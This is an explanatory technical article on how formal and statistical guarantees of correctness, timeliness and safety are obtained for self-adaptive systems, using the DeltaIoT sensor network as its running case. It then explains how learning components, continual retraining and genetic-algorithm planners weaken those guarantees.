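# Formal guarantees of correctness and safety for learning components in self-adaptive systems

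## What is a self-adaptive system, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs. For example, a web service may start extra servers when traffic rises and shut them down at night. Engineers build software this way when they cannot know operating conditions such as load, network state or user habits in advance. The same uncertainty makes it hard to guarantee that the software will behave correctly. Engineers can analyse a conventional program before release, but a self-adaptive system selects some of its configurations after release, using measurements that were not available when the design was last checked.

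A guarantee about a self-adaptive system is a proved statement that a property holds, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Researchers know several ways to obtain guarantees when programmers have written every rule the system follows. Guarantees are harder to obtain when part of the system learns from data or searches for plans with a randomised method. The techniques for systems without learning come first because the later ones build on them.

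### The managing system and its loop

A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the work users want, and the managing system observes and changes the managed system.

In DeltaIoT, a test case that many researchers in the field use, the managed system is a network of wireless sensors on the computer science campus of KU Leuven in Belgium. The sensors control access to laboratories, detect people in rooms and measure temperature. Each sits on a mote, a small battery-powered computer with a radio. Motes far from the central gateway send their packets through other motes, called their parents. Weather and nearby WiFi disturb the links, and traffic fluctuates because motion sensors report only when somebody moves.

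The managing system can adjust each mote's transmission power and the share of its packets that goes to each parent. Raising the power reduces packet loss but shortens battery life. Sending packets around a noisy link also reduces loss, but they may then queue at motes along the detour.

An adaptation option is one configuration that the system could switch to, and the adaptation space is the set of all such options. The space grows fast. If shares change in steps of 20%, a mote with two parents has six possible splits, and three such motes give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, which is the size of the adaptation space in the 15-mote version of DeltaIoT. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) also uses a version with 37 motes and 4,096 options. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi,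 Weyns and Quin, 2021) uses a scenario with the same number of options, in which the managing system's only goal is to minimise packet loss.

Most managing systems in this literature follow the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, around shared knowledge). In DeltaIoT the monitor collects data on packet loss, energy use, traffic and the noise on each link, and writes it into the knowledge. The knowledge also holds runtime models of the system and its environment, which the monitor keeps up to date during operation. The analyser decides whether the network needs a change and, if so, uses the runtime models to estimate how each adaptation option would perform. The planner picks the option that best meets the goals and turns it into steps, such as "send 60% of mote 7's packets over link 3". The executor sends those steps to the motes.

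Any part of this loop can contain a learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Supervised learning fits a function to labelled examples, for example to predict the packet loss of an option from its settings and the current noise. Reinforcement learning tries actions, observes a reward and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate plans and creates new ones by recombining and mutating the better ones. It is a search method rather than a learning method, but its output is no easier for a programmer to predict.

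*Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 papers that put machine learning into a MAPE-K loop and found six uses for the learning.

| Use of learning | Papers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating or changing adaptation rules and policies | 36 | revising a policy as the workload changes |
| Predicting or analysing resource use | 23 | forecasting battery drain or processor load |
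| Keeping runtime models up to date | 18 | re-estimating a reliability model |
| Reducing a large adaptation space | 16 | predicting which options are worth analysing |
| Detecting or predicting anomalies | 12 | noticing abnormal traffic in a network |
| Collecting knowledge that nobody had beforehand | 4 | building a performance model from nothing |

Learning supports analysis in 83 of the 109 papers and planning in 57, and many papers use it for both. Learning is therefore used mostly in the two steps where the managing system makes its decision, which are also the steps most guarantees concern.

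### Correctness, timeliness and safety

Three properties matter for the decisions of a managing system.

Correctness means every configuration or action the managing system applies satisfies its specification. If DeltaIoT's specification is "packet loss below 10%", correctness requires every routing the executor sends out to meet that limit, and meeting it on average over many decisions is not enough.

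Timeliness means that the managing system reaches its decision, and the decision takes effect, before the deadline. The 15-mote network works in cycles of nine and a half minutes. For the first eight minutes, the motes send data to the gateway while the managing system analyses its options. In the last minute and a half, the motes receive their new settings. Even a better routing is too late for that cycle if it is ready only after nine minutes.

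Safety means that the running system never enters a forbidden state, or does so with at most a stated probability. In DeltaIoT, where the stakes are fairly low, a designer might still forbid any state in which a door sensor has no route to the gateway.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A correct decision can come too late. A network that always runs at full power may never cut off a door sensor but still exceed its specified energy limit. If half the motes have switched to a new routing while the rest still follow the old one, a packet may circle between them, even though each routing is correct when the whole network uses it. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, therefore require properties to hold before, during and after an adaptation.

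They also separate properties of the managed system, such as the network's packet loss, latency and energy use, from properties of the adaptation process, such as stability, overshoot and settling time. Settling time is the time between the moment the managing system detects a need to adapt and the moment the managed system reaches the desired state. Suppose interference pushes packet loss to 14%, the monitor detects this, and the loss falls back below 10% two cycles (19 minutes) later. That is the settling time, however quickly the planner found its answer. An engineer has to measure it on the network, because the return to the desired state can only be observed there. A proof that the chosen routing is correct does not establish the settling time. It does not establish stability either, because a loop that switches between two correct routings every cycle is unstable.

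### Calculating a guarantee exactly

When nothing in the loop learns, guarantees are usually calculated from a model of the managed system. The standard model for systems with both choice and chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, r) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state r. A strategy picks one action in every state, which leaves only chance and turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

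In a small example of the method, with invented numbers, a packet starts at a mote that can send it straight to the gateway or through a relay. The model has four states: at the mote, at the relay, delivered and lost. The direct link loses 12% of packets, the link to the relay loses 3%, and the link from the relay to the gateway loses 5%. A probabilistic requirement limits the probability of some event. Here, the probability that the packet is eventually lost must be at most 0.10.

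Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities from the model by exhaustive analysis. The common algorithm, value iteration, gives every state a number V, which starts at 1 for "delivered" and 0 for the rest. It then updates all the other states repeatedly by the rule

V_new(s) = max over actions a of Σ_r P(s, a, r) · V_old(r).

After one round the relay has the value 0.95 and the mote 0.88, since only the direct link can deliver a packet in a single step. After another round the mote has the larger of 0.88 and 0.97 × 0.95, which is 0.9215. Further rounds change nothing. The best strategy therefore uses the relay and loses 7.85% of packets, which meets the requirement. The calculation uses no sampling, so the result is exact for the model. In models with cycles the values only approach the answer, so a reliable tool also computes upper bounds and stops once the values and bounds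 are close enough.

An adaptation option in DeltaIoT sets the percentage of packets sent on each route instead of choosing a single route. With 40% of packets on the direct link, the loss is 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 7.85% = 9.51%, which is within the limit. With 60%, it is 10.34%, which exceeds the limit. Of the six possible splits, three pass (0, 20 and 40% direct). If every transmission uses the same energy, the planner should choose 40%, because the direct route needs one transmission and the relay route needs two. The MAPE-K loop applies the same procedure at full scale. It computes the qualities of each option, discards those that break a limit, and chooses the remaining option that uses the least energy.

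Exhaustive analysis becomes difficult for large systems because the number of states multiplies with every mote, queue and counter in the model. In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) ran the probabilistic model checker PRISM inside the loop of the real 15-mote network and allowed eight minutes per cycle for the analysis. On average, PRISM finished analysing about 8 of the 216 options in that time.

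### Estimating a guarantee from simulations

Statistical model checking replaces the exhaustive calculation with simulation. The tool fixes an adaptation option, runs many random simulations of the runtime model and counts those in which a packet is lost. The fraction with a loss estimates the true probability of loss, with a statistical bound on the error.

Hoeffding's bound, which for yes-or-no outcomes also goes by the name of Okamoto, covers every possible true probability. Let p be the true value, p̂ the observed fraction and k the number of independent runs. Then

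Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2kε²).

To keep this chance of error at or below δ, the tool needs k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. The 4,096-option study of DeltaIoT uses an error of ε = 0.01 and a confidence of 90%, so δ = 0.1. The bound is then ln(20) / 0.0002, or 14,979 runs for each option and about 61 million runs for all 4,096 options in every adaptation cycle.

The number of runs required does not depend on the size of the model, which is a great attraction of the method, although each run of a larger model takes longer. Cutting the error to a fifth requires 25 times as many runs. When Weyns and Iftikhar reduced the error from 0.05 to 0.01 at 95% confidence, the time for one packet-loss query rose from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds, a factor of 24, close to the predicted 25. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% less than doubled the time.

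The 90% applies to each option separately, so across 4,096 options the bound allows an average of about 410 estimates to miss by more than the stated error. The planner increases the risk of relying on one of these estimates by picking the option that looks best, since it may look best because its simulations happened to go well. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) explains this effect with fair coins. If someone repeats a coin-tossing experiment a million times, keeps only the repetition with the most heads, and computes a 95% confidence interval from those tosses, they will conclude far too often that the coin is biased.

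The tool can correct this in two ways. It can simulate the winner again, which in DeltaIoT takes another 14,979 runs and supports a claim about that option only. Or it can divide the permitted error probability of 0.1 among all 4,096 options, so that all the estimates are right simultaneously with 90% confidence. By Hoeffding's bound, this takes about 56,600 runs per option, or 232 million in total. It also supports the claim that no other option in the model has a packet loss more than two percentage points below the winner's.

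Practical tools often stop after far fewer runs than these figures suggest. Part of this reduction is legitimate, because Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 runs, while Clopper-Pearson requires at most 9,701 for the same guarantee.

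The rest of the saving comes from a flawed stopping rule. Uppaal-SMC, the statistical model checker that Weyns and Iftikhar use, recomputes a confidence interval after each run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Each interval would be valid if the number of runs had been fixed beforehand. But here the number of runs depends on the data, so the stated confidence no longer holds for the final interval. Kueffner and colleagues demonstrate this problem on a four-state model.

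How much this matters in practice varies. Budde and colleagues list the default early-stopping method of Uppaal-SMC among the unsound ones and find that its true confidence sometimes falls below the stated level. They tested a related stopping rule, for average rewards instead of probabilities, on 44 benchmark cases at a nominal confidence of 95%. The intervals contained the right value 93.7% of the time on average, but only 72.3% in the worst case. The average may be good enough for a campus sensor network, but a certifier signing off one particular system cannot know in advance whether it resembles the average case or the worst one. Early stopping can be made sound with confidence sequences, which Kueffner and colleagues use. These are intervals that hold simultaneously at all sample sizes, so a tool can check the data any number of times.

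### ActivFORMS, a complete loop with guarantees

ActivFORMS combines these pieces. Weyns and Iftikhar designed it for building a whole MAPE-K loop, with guarantees for both the loop and the options it selects. Apart from routine updates of model parameters, it has no learning component of the kind in the table above.

Before deployment, the engineer writes the monitor, analyser, planner and executor as timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks. A conventional model checker then verifies, for example, that the loop never deadlocks and that the executor eventually carries out every planned step. For DeltaIoT, this takes an average of 1.55 seconds. During the check, small stand-in models replace the network and the statistical tool, so the result covers only the paths that the stand-ins exercise.

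A virtual machine executes the verified automata directly, which avoids the mistakes that could arise in translating them into program code. The verified properties hold for the running loop as long as the virtual machine follows the semantics of the modelling language. Extensive testing supports this assumption, but it has not been proven.

At runtime the analyser calls Uppaal-SMC for each adaptation option. The planner discards the options whose estimated packet loss exceeds 10% and picks the one that uses the least energy from the rest. If no option qualifies, or the analyser runs out of time before finding one, the loop switches to a failsafe setting in which every mote transmits at full power and sends each packet to all its parents. Operators can also add a goal while the system runs. The virtual machine waits until all four parts of the loop are idle, transfers their state and continues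 with the new, verified models.

On the physical 15-mote network, with an error of 0.01 and 90% confidence for packet loss, the ActivFORMS loop took 37 seconds on average to analyse its options and adapt. Over twelve hours, mean packet loss was 4.9% and mean energy use was 12.5 coulombs. Running the failsafe setting all the time, which is close to common practice, gave 2.6% and 17.2 coulombs. The version with exhaustive checking did slightly worse than ActivFORMS, with 6.1% and 13.3 coulombs. It analysed each option exactly, but had time for so few that it usually missed the good ones. A more rigorous method can therefore lead a managing system to worse decisions when the deadline is fixed.

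The statistical guarantee covers the planner's estimates but not always its decisions, because the planner compares the estimate with the limit and ignores the margin of error. In one decision that Weyns and Iftikhar describe, it selects an option with an estimated packet loss of 9.5%, when the limit is 10%. With a margin of one percentage point, the true value in the model could be 10.5%, which breaks the requirement. The guarantee would cover every decision if the planner accepted an option only when the upper end of the interval was within the limit, which here means an estimate of 9% or less. This rule would use some extra energy, since it excludes low-energy options near the limit.

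### What every guarantee assumes

Cheng and colleagues describe formal requirements as often having an "assume/guarantee" form: if certain conditions hold, the function delivers certain results. All guarantees about self-adaptive systems have this form, even when no one states the conditions. Four conditions recur: the model matches the world, the specification captures what people want, the tool is sound, and the answer arrives in time.

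The match between model and world is usually the weakest of the four. A statistical guarantee applies to the runtime model, so more simulation runs give a better estimate of the model's behavior but don't make the model represent the network more accurately. ActivFORMS requires the engineer to know, or be able to determine, the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities. For DeltaIoT's simulator, Weyns and Iftikhar recorded the noise on a link for a week and treated it as normally distributed. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for rejecting normality. This doesn't confirm that the noise is normally distributed, and one week of data includes no change of season. Weyns and Iftikhar call for testing or simulation of the whole system alongside the formal results.

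No verification tool can determine whether a specification is the right one. DeltaIoT's actual requirement limits the average packet loss over twelve hours to 10%. A network that loses 40% of its packets in the first hour and 5% in each of the next eleven meets this requirement, because its average loss is just under 8%. The requirement might still be inadequate for security staff who rely on the door sensors during that first hour.

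Early stopping is only one way a tool can become unsound. Budde and colleagues recall that the usual stopping rule for value iteration in exhaustive checkers turned out to permit arbitrarily wrong results, and tool builders had to fix it. A complete argument also has to cover the software around the checker, including the virtual machine and the code that feeds measurements into the model.

Large adaptation spaces can take too long to verify. ActivFORMS leaves real-time systems out of its scope and assumes that the environment changes much more slowly than the loop adapts. On a simulated network of 25 motes, verifying each option took about 0.2 seconds at an error of 0.01. At that speed, 4,096 options would still take roughly 14 minutes in a cycle that allows eight, and the 37-mote network is larger than the one timed. Loosening the error to 0.05 makes verification fast enough, because Hoeffding's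 bound then requires only 600 runs per option, but a margin of five percentage points around a limit of 10% leaves many options undecided. In the 16 papers in the table that use learning to reduce a large adaptation space, a learning component instead predicts which options are worth verifying, and the tool never examines the rest.

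## Why does learning weaken the guarantees?

The methods described so far assume that the property is stated and that the system stays the same. Learning undermines these assumptions in several separate ways, so fixing one problem often leaves the others unsolved.

### Missing specifications

A programmer can state exactly what a sorting routine must do, but nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a classifier on labelled pictures. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes learned components as lacking explicit semantics and as highly sensitive to the data they encounter. A verification tool therefore has no exact statement to check the component against, and the assumption that the specification captures what people want fails from the start.

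Engineers usually substitute an average. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write the requirement on a model with parameters θ as

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where x is an input, y is the right answer, φ is a penalty and E is the average over the distribution that produces the data. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.05 requires the model to be right on at least 95% of inputs. This is precise but weaker than correctness, since all the errors could fall on the noisiest afternoons, when the network most needs to adapt.

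The problem is smaller when engineers can specify an acceptable decision, even if they can't specify the component that makes it. Nobody can say which weights a neural planner for DeltaIoT should have, but they can check any routing it picks against a limit of 10% packet loss. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) points out that engineers can often list forbidden actions for each state without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Engineers can't check a pedestrian detector this way, because the check would itself have to determine whether a pedestrian is present.

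### Data that depend on the system's own decisions

Standard results in learning theory assume that training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that the component's later inputs come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the error on held-out examples predicts the error in use. A managing system breaks the assumption by adapting, because each adaptation affects what it measures next.

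In this example, a network can measure a link only by sending packets over it, and a mote has two links that each lose 10% of their packets. The managing system tries ten packets on each link, keeps the one with fewer losses and abandons the other. On average, the estimated loss is then 5% for the kept link and 15% for the abandoned one. As more packets cross the kept link, its estimate rises towards 10%. The abandoned link's estimate stays at 15%, and the system cannot detect whether that link later improves to 2%. Testing the learner on its own data would miss the mistake, since almost all the data come from the kept link. Hoeffding's bound does not help either, because the number of packets sent on a link depends on earlier losses.

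A system's decisions also change its environment. Moving traffic onto a relay fills the relay's queue, so a delay estimate learned under light load no longer applies. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this action-induced non-stationarity. Its main example is the ride-sharing company Lyft, whose software learns which driver to send to which passenger. Each assignment moves a driver across the city, which changes the choices available for the next request.

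For reinforcement learning, Anisimov and colleagues describe the problem as a circular dependency: the states an agent visits depend on its policy, so a test on the states the old policy visited is weak evidence about a new policy. They avoid this dependency by imposing the safety constraint in every state where an unsafe action is available, whether or not the agent ever visits it. This requires a complete list of such states, which is feasible in a small grid but much harder on a road.

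Error margins around learned predictions have the same weakness. Conformal prediction sets the width of a margin from the errors on a calibration set. Its guarantee requires new data to be exchangeable with that set, meaning that the order of the combined data carries no information. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee is therefore weakest when new interventions shift the data distribution. A managing system makes such an intervention when it switches to a configuration it has never used.

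### A component that changes after verification

A proof about a neural network covers one particular set of parameters. If the network keeps learning, the first update changes those parameters, and the proof no longer applies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues stress that even benign updates can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys earlier behaviour. Repeating every check after each update is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because the original data are no longer available.

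Verifying a component together with its learning rule can make the model much larger. A model checker can analyse a fixed strategy, but a learner's strategy changes with experience, so the model's state must also include the learner's current parameters. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of 64 parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are 2^2048 possible settings, or roughly 10^616, and in the worst case the model needs a copy of every original state for each setting.

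A more practical approach restricts the parameter values that training can reach. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region around the verified values and prove that every point in it meets the requirement. Training may then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the software moves the parameters back into the region whenever an update takes them outside it. If the region is a box, the software can do this by clipping each parameter to its permitted range. Anisimov and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning in two grid worlds, one of them a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Their agents learned a new task and provably kept their safe behaviour on the old one. Agents trained with a common alternative, which only penalises changes to important parameters, lost some of that safe behaviour.

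The certificate covers only the old task. If a new hole opens in the ice, an agent can fall into it even though its policy is still inside the certified region. The region may also be too small to contain a good policy for the new conditions, especially in deep networks, where the bounds used in the proof become loose.

### Untested actions and late answers

Reinforcement learning threatens safety directly because some of the actions it tries are untested. Suppose the managing system of the 15-mote network picks one of its 216 options at random in 5% of cycles. With about 152 cycles a day, the network would run a random routing seven or eight times a day. If even one option leaves a door sensor without a route, the system will eventually try it. Fewer trials would lower this risk, but the abandoned link in the earlier example would go unmeasured for longer.

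Lyft's engineers dealt with the risk through extensive switchback experiments, alternating the live service between the old and new policies before the global rollout. Such trials are reasonable when a bad decision delays a passenger by a few minutes, but they would be hard to justify for a controller whose first serious mistake could injure somebody.

Many learning components never need to experiment on the managed system. For example, Gheibi and colleagues describe a sensor-network classifier that learns from the analyser's results for earlier adaptation options. Its training adds no risky actions, but it also learns any errors in the runtime model that produced those results.

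Learning also makes timeliness harder to guarantee, because the time for training or for a genetic search depends on the data, the random starting point and the stopping rule. By contrast, a trained neural network of fixed size performs the same calculations for every prediction, so its running time is fairly predictable. Suppose retraining takes five minutes on average but exceeds an eight-minute deadline in 2% of cycles. A system that retrained in every cycle would then miss about three deadlines a day. Stopping at the deadline and using the best result so far restores timeliness, but that result may not be good enough.

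Learning can also be too slow to respond to a disturbance even when every decision is on time. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that Behdin and colleagues describe, takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and collect the data for the next update. An update cycle that long cannot help with interference that lasts twenty minutes.

### Small errors over many decisions

If a component is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it makes 200 decisions without a mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%. DeltaIoT makes that many decisions in less than 32 hours. To have a 99% chance of getting all 200 right, the component could be wrong only about once in 20,000 decisions.

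The calculation applies to any fallible component, including a statistical model checker, but the model checker is easier to make more reliable. By Hoeffding's bound, it needs only about 3.5 times as many simulation runs to reduce the chance of a bad estimate from 10% to one in 20,000. More training data gives no comparable assurance for a learner whose own decisions determine which data it gets.

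It is generous to assume that errors are independent. A learner that misjudges the conditions on a stormy afternoon may be wrong in every cycle until evening. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more days without any error, but the bad days have more of them. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can only bound the probability of at least one error by adding up their individual probabilities. At 1% per decision, this upper bound reaches 100% after 100 decisions and no longer rules anything out. Anisimov and colleagues find the same flaw in an earlier method for safe policy updates, whose bound on the probability of a violation grows with the length of the run until it is vacuous.

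Harm can accumulate even when no single decision breaks a limit. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, warns that the negative side effects of adaptation choices can add up and gradually move a system away from its goals. In a sensor network, routing choices that each use slightly too much energy would drain the batteries months early, even if every choice met the packet-loss limit.

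### What researchers in the field have said

These difficulties were familiar before the current generation of AI systems. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-stage survey of researchers. The first stage, an online questionnaire about current practice, had 54 participants. The second, a questionnaire about future challenges, had 51, of whom 37 had attended one of the field's conferences in 2019 or a seminar in January 2020, and 14 were experts invited separately.

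The second questionnaire asked why uncertainty is hard to handle in safety-critical self-adaptive systems such as self-driving cars. Participants could tick any of four challenges and add their own. Of the 51 participants, 44 (86%) ticked providing assurances that the system meets its goals, the most for any challenge. More than half ticked each of the other three, which were scalability, the integration of machine learning, and adapting before a problem occurs.

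Only three of the written comments dealt specifically with machine learning, and one of them named formal guarantees as the real challenge. Seven comments urged caution, for example because a learning system may behave incorrectly while it is still gaining experience. Yet 36 of the 51 thought that self-adaptive systems could cope with at least some unanticipated changes, and learning was the means they mentioned most often. Hezavehi and colleagues considered learning and genetic algorithms perhaps the most promising route, but cautioned that guarantees of correctness, timeliness and safety are hard to provide for them.

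The 86% are respondents who agreed with an option on a printed list, and the question they were answering presupposed the difficulty. The survey used a convenience sample, and people who go to conferences on self-adaptation probably care more about assurance than most engineers do. It also predates the arrival of large language models in the field. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) discusses their use for tasks such as revising a system's requirements during operation.

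*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) still calls trustworthiness a central open problem when data and uncertainty drive adaptation. Farrell and colleagues, reporting on the discussions of 30 participants at a June 2024 workshop, see progress in analysing neural networks in isolation but regard turning those results into guarantees for whole systems as an open problem. They also want verification to continue throughout a system's life. Their report gives no vote counts, so it cannot show whether opinion has shifted since the survey.

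### Should the component stop learning?

Freezing a component after training keeps the verified version in place and ends experiments on the live system, but a fixed component goes out of date. In the earlier four-state example, the relay route lost 7.85% of packets, and three of the six traffic splits met the 10% limit. If the loss on the link from the relay to the gateway rises from 5% to 9%, the relay route loses 11.73% and no split meets the limit. Verification using a runtime model with frozen parameters would still accept the same three splits, because its calculation, though exact, would use the old 5% loss rate.

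Learning can repair this. A component that counts lost packets would record about 90 losses per 1,000 packets on that link. It could update the model with an estimate of 9%, plus or minus about two percentage points, and the model checker could then reject all six splits. Gheibi and colleagues mention a Bayesian estimator for this purpose. Knowledge from operation can also make verification easier. Cheng and colleagues observe that many quantities unknown during development have definite values at runtime, so a tool has fewer states to explore.

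This kind of learning weakens a guarantee much less than a learned planner does, because the estimate has a clear meaning and a margin of error, and a conventional tool still checks the decision. Some evidence suggests that learning can also improve decisions. In *Verify, Augment, Improve*, Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues (2026) used past mistakes to extend a managing system's knowledge. On two test systems, this reduced the error of adaptation decisions and helped the systems meet their requirements more often, with average gains of 6.89% and 10.88%.

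Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that a deployed reinforcement learner should never stop learning if it still receives a reliable reward signal and no policy within its reach is optimal. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a continual learner kept its performance. Among their commercial examples, Lyft's system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue, and Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, which users accepted at a 28% higher rate.

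They also answer the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively. They argue that fixed policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. This refutes the idea that a frozen component stays safe indefinitely, but it does not establish that a continual learner is safer, and they themselves advise practitioners to keep a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Revenue and acceptance rates measure average performance, and a programmer can ignore a bad code suggestion with almost no consequence.

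Freezing a learning component is better when a wrong decision could do irreversible harm and conditions change more slowly than engineers can retrain and re-verify the component. It is also better when feedback is unreliable, since a failing sensor can cause the component to learn the wrong behavior. Sometimes there is also nothing left to learn, and Behdin and colleagues cite a checkers program that already plays perfectly. However, a frozen component still lacks an exact specification, and its decisions still influence the data it receives.

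A frozen component loses performance between updates and needs a new round of assurance at each one. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing certification, because every test report and external approval refers to one exact set of parameters. Retraining a whole model changes all its weights, so *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls for regression tests of the full system against a frozen baseline. Smaller updates can require less testing. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that preserves a component's contract with the rest of the system may need only local checks.

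The more work it takes to verify an update, the longer the best interval between updates. Let K be the hours of work needed to retrain and re-verify once, and let the daily loss from an outdated component, measured in equivalent hours of work, grow by c each day. With an update every T days, the average daily total is K/T + cT/2, which is lowest at T = √(2K/c). If c is a quarter of an hour and an update takes 8 hours, the best interval is 8 days. If certification raises the work to 400 hours, the best interval is 57 days, and users spend most of that time with an older model.

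Real drift is less regular, so a fixed schedule makes some updates unnecessarily and others too late. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that retraining after every minor shift is not always optimal when retraining is expensive. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining only on evidence of change used up to 40% less energy than a fixed schedule, provided a reliable detector was available. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds two options, alerting a person and returning to an earlier model, each with its own drawbacks. An earlier model already has test results, but they may describe conditions that no longer hold.

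In a safety-critical system, engineers must re-verify the learning component before drift could use up its verified safety margin. If that could happen within 30 days, they must re-verify before then, even if the cheapest interval is 57 days.

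## What can be promised about a genetic algorithm that plans at runtime?

A genetic algorithm starts a new search whenever the managing system needs a plan, and it scores the candidates with the current runtime model. It has no trained parameters that could go out of date. But the search is random, so two runs on the same problem can return different plans, and either plan may be invalid. Mathematicians have proved that some genetic algorithms eventually find the best plan, but without a useful limit on how long this takes, so most claims about speed and reliability rest on experiments.

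### Assigning roles on a production line

*A Genetic Algorithm for Self-Optimization in Safety-Critical Resource-Flow Systems* (Siefert, Nafz and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner from Augsburg University for production lines whose machines can take over each other's work. Each machine, or agent, has capabilities such as drilling or polishing. The task is the sequence of capabilities every workpiece needs. A role specifies where an agent gets a workpiece, which steps the workpiece has already had, which capabilities the agent applies and where it sends the workpiece next. When a drill breaks, the line needs a new set of roles.

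The algorithm searches for one in seven steps:

1. It creates a population of random candidates. Each candidate is a complete allocation, with one role for every agent.
2. It computes each candidate's fitness, a score that drops sharply for every broken constraint. The score drops slightly if an agent has to apply several capabilities, because changing tools takes time.
3. It selects parents at random, in proportion to fitness. A candidate with a fitness of 80 is twice as likely to become a parent as one with 40.
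4. In crossover, it cuts two parents at the same point in the list of agents and swaps the ends. A child might take the roles of agents 1 to 4 from one parent and the rest from the other.
5. In mutation, it changes each of the children's roles with a small probability, about 9% in the tests with 17 agents. One mutation rule redirects a workpiece to a different neighbour, another adds a missing step of the task, and another replaces the whole role.
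6. It copies the three best candidates of the old generation into the new one, which is known as elitism. Without elitism, the runtime rose so much that Siefert and colleagues considered the algorithm unusable.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until a candidate satisfies every constraint or the number of generations reaches a limit. It doesn't continue to the optimal plan, because that took too long on larger lines.

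### Why penalties do not exclude invalid plans

Crossover can produce an invalid child from two valid parents. Suppose that in one parent agent 4 sends workpieces to agent 7, while in the other agent 7 receives them from agent 2. A cut between agents 4 and 7 can produce a child in which agent 4 sends workpieces to agent 7, but agent 7 expects them from agent 2.

Siefert and colleagues keep invalid plans in the population because allowing only valid ones would severely restrict the search and require specially designed crossover and mutation. An invalid plan may also be only one mutation away from a good valid one.

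A penalty only lowers a candidate's rank, so if every candidate is invalid when the algorithm reaches its generation limit, the best one is invalid too. This happened in about 10% of the tests with 17 agents, a population of 50 and a limit of 50,000 generations. The Augsburg design includes a result checker that rejects such plans, but this still leaves the line without a valid plan.

If the penalties are badly chosen, an invalid plan can score higher than a valid one. Suppose a candidate starts with 100 points and loses 20 for each broken constraint and 3 for each surplus capability. A valid plan with eight surplus capabilities scores 76, while an otherwise perfect plan with one broken constraint scores 80. To prevent this, the penalty for one broken constraint must exceed the largest possible total of the quality penalties.

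### What the convergence theorems prove

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, studied the textbook version of the algorithm, which has selection, crossover and mutation but no elitism. He modelled it as a Markov chain in which each state is a whole population. With n candidates of l bits each, there are 2^(nl) states. Mutation flips each bit with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, so it turns population i into population j with probability

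m_ij = p^H · (1 − p)^(nl − H),

where H is the number of bits in which the two populations differ. This number is always positive. Rudolph shows that the same holds for a full generation of crossover, mutation and selection, so any population can follow any other. In the long run, every population therefore keeps a fixed positive probability, including those that lack the best plan. The canonical algorithm finds the optimum and loses it again infinitely often, and the probability that the current population contains it does not tend to 1.

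If a genetic algorithm stores the best plan found so far, the probability that the stored plan is optimal tends to 1 as the number of generations grows. Rudolph keeps this plan in an extra slot in the population that takes no part in breeding. Mutation eventually produces the optimum, the algorithm copies it into the slot, and no later step can remove it.

Rudolph's theorems do not cover algorithms that also use the stored plan as a parent, as the Augsburg algorithm does, but he cites earlier proofs for that case. *Statistical and Computational Tradeoff in Genetic Algorithm-Based Estimation* (2017) states the result for elitist algorithms: if the mutation probability is positive, the gap between the best fitness found and the best possible fitness converges to zero with probability one.

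These results hold in the limit, so they don't bound how long the planner takes to find the best option. Guessing at random among the 216 options of the 15-mote DeltaIoT network, while remembering the best one so far, also converges with probability one. It takes 993 guesses to have a 99% chance of trying the best option, whereas checking every option in turn takes at most 216 checks. Rudolph himself calls convergence "not of practical interest" on its own, because a computer can enumerate any finite search space in finite time.

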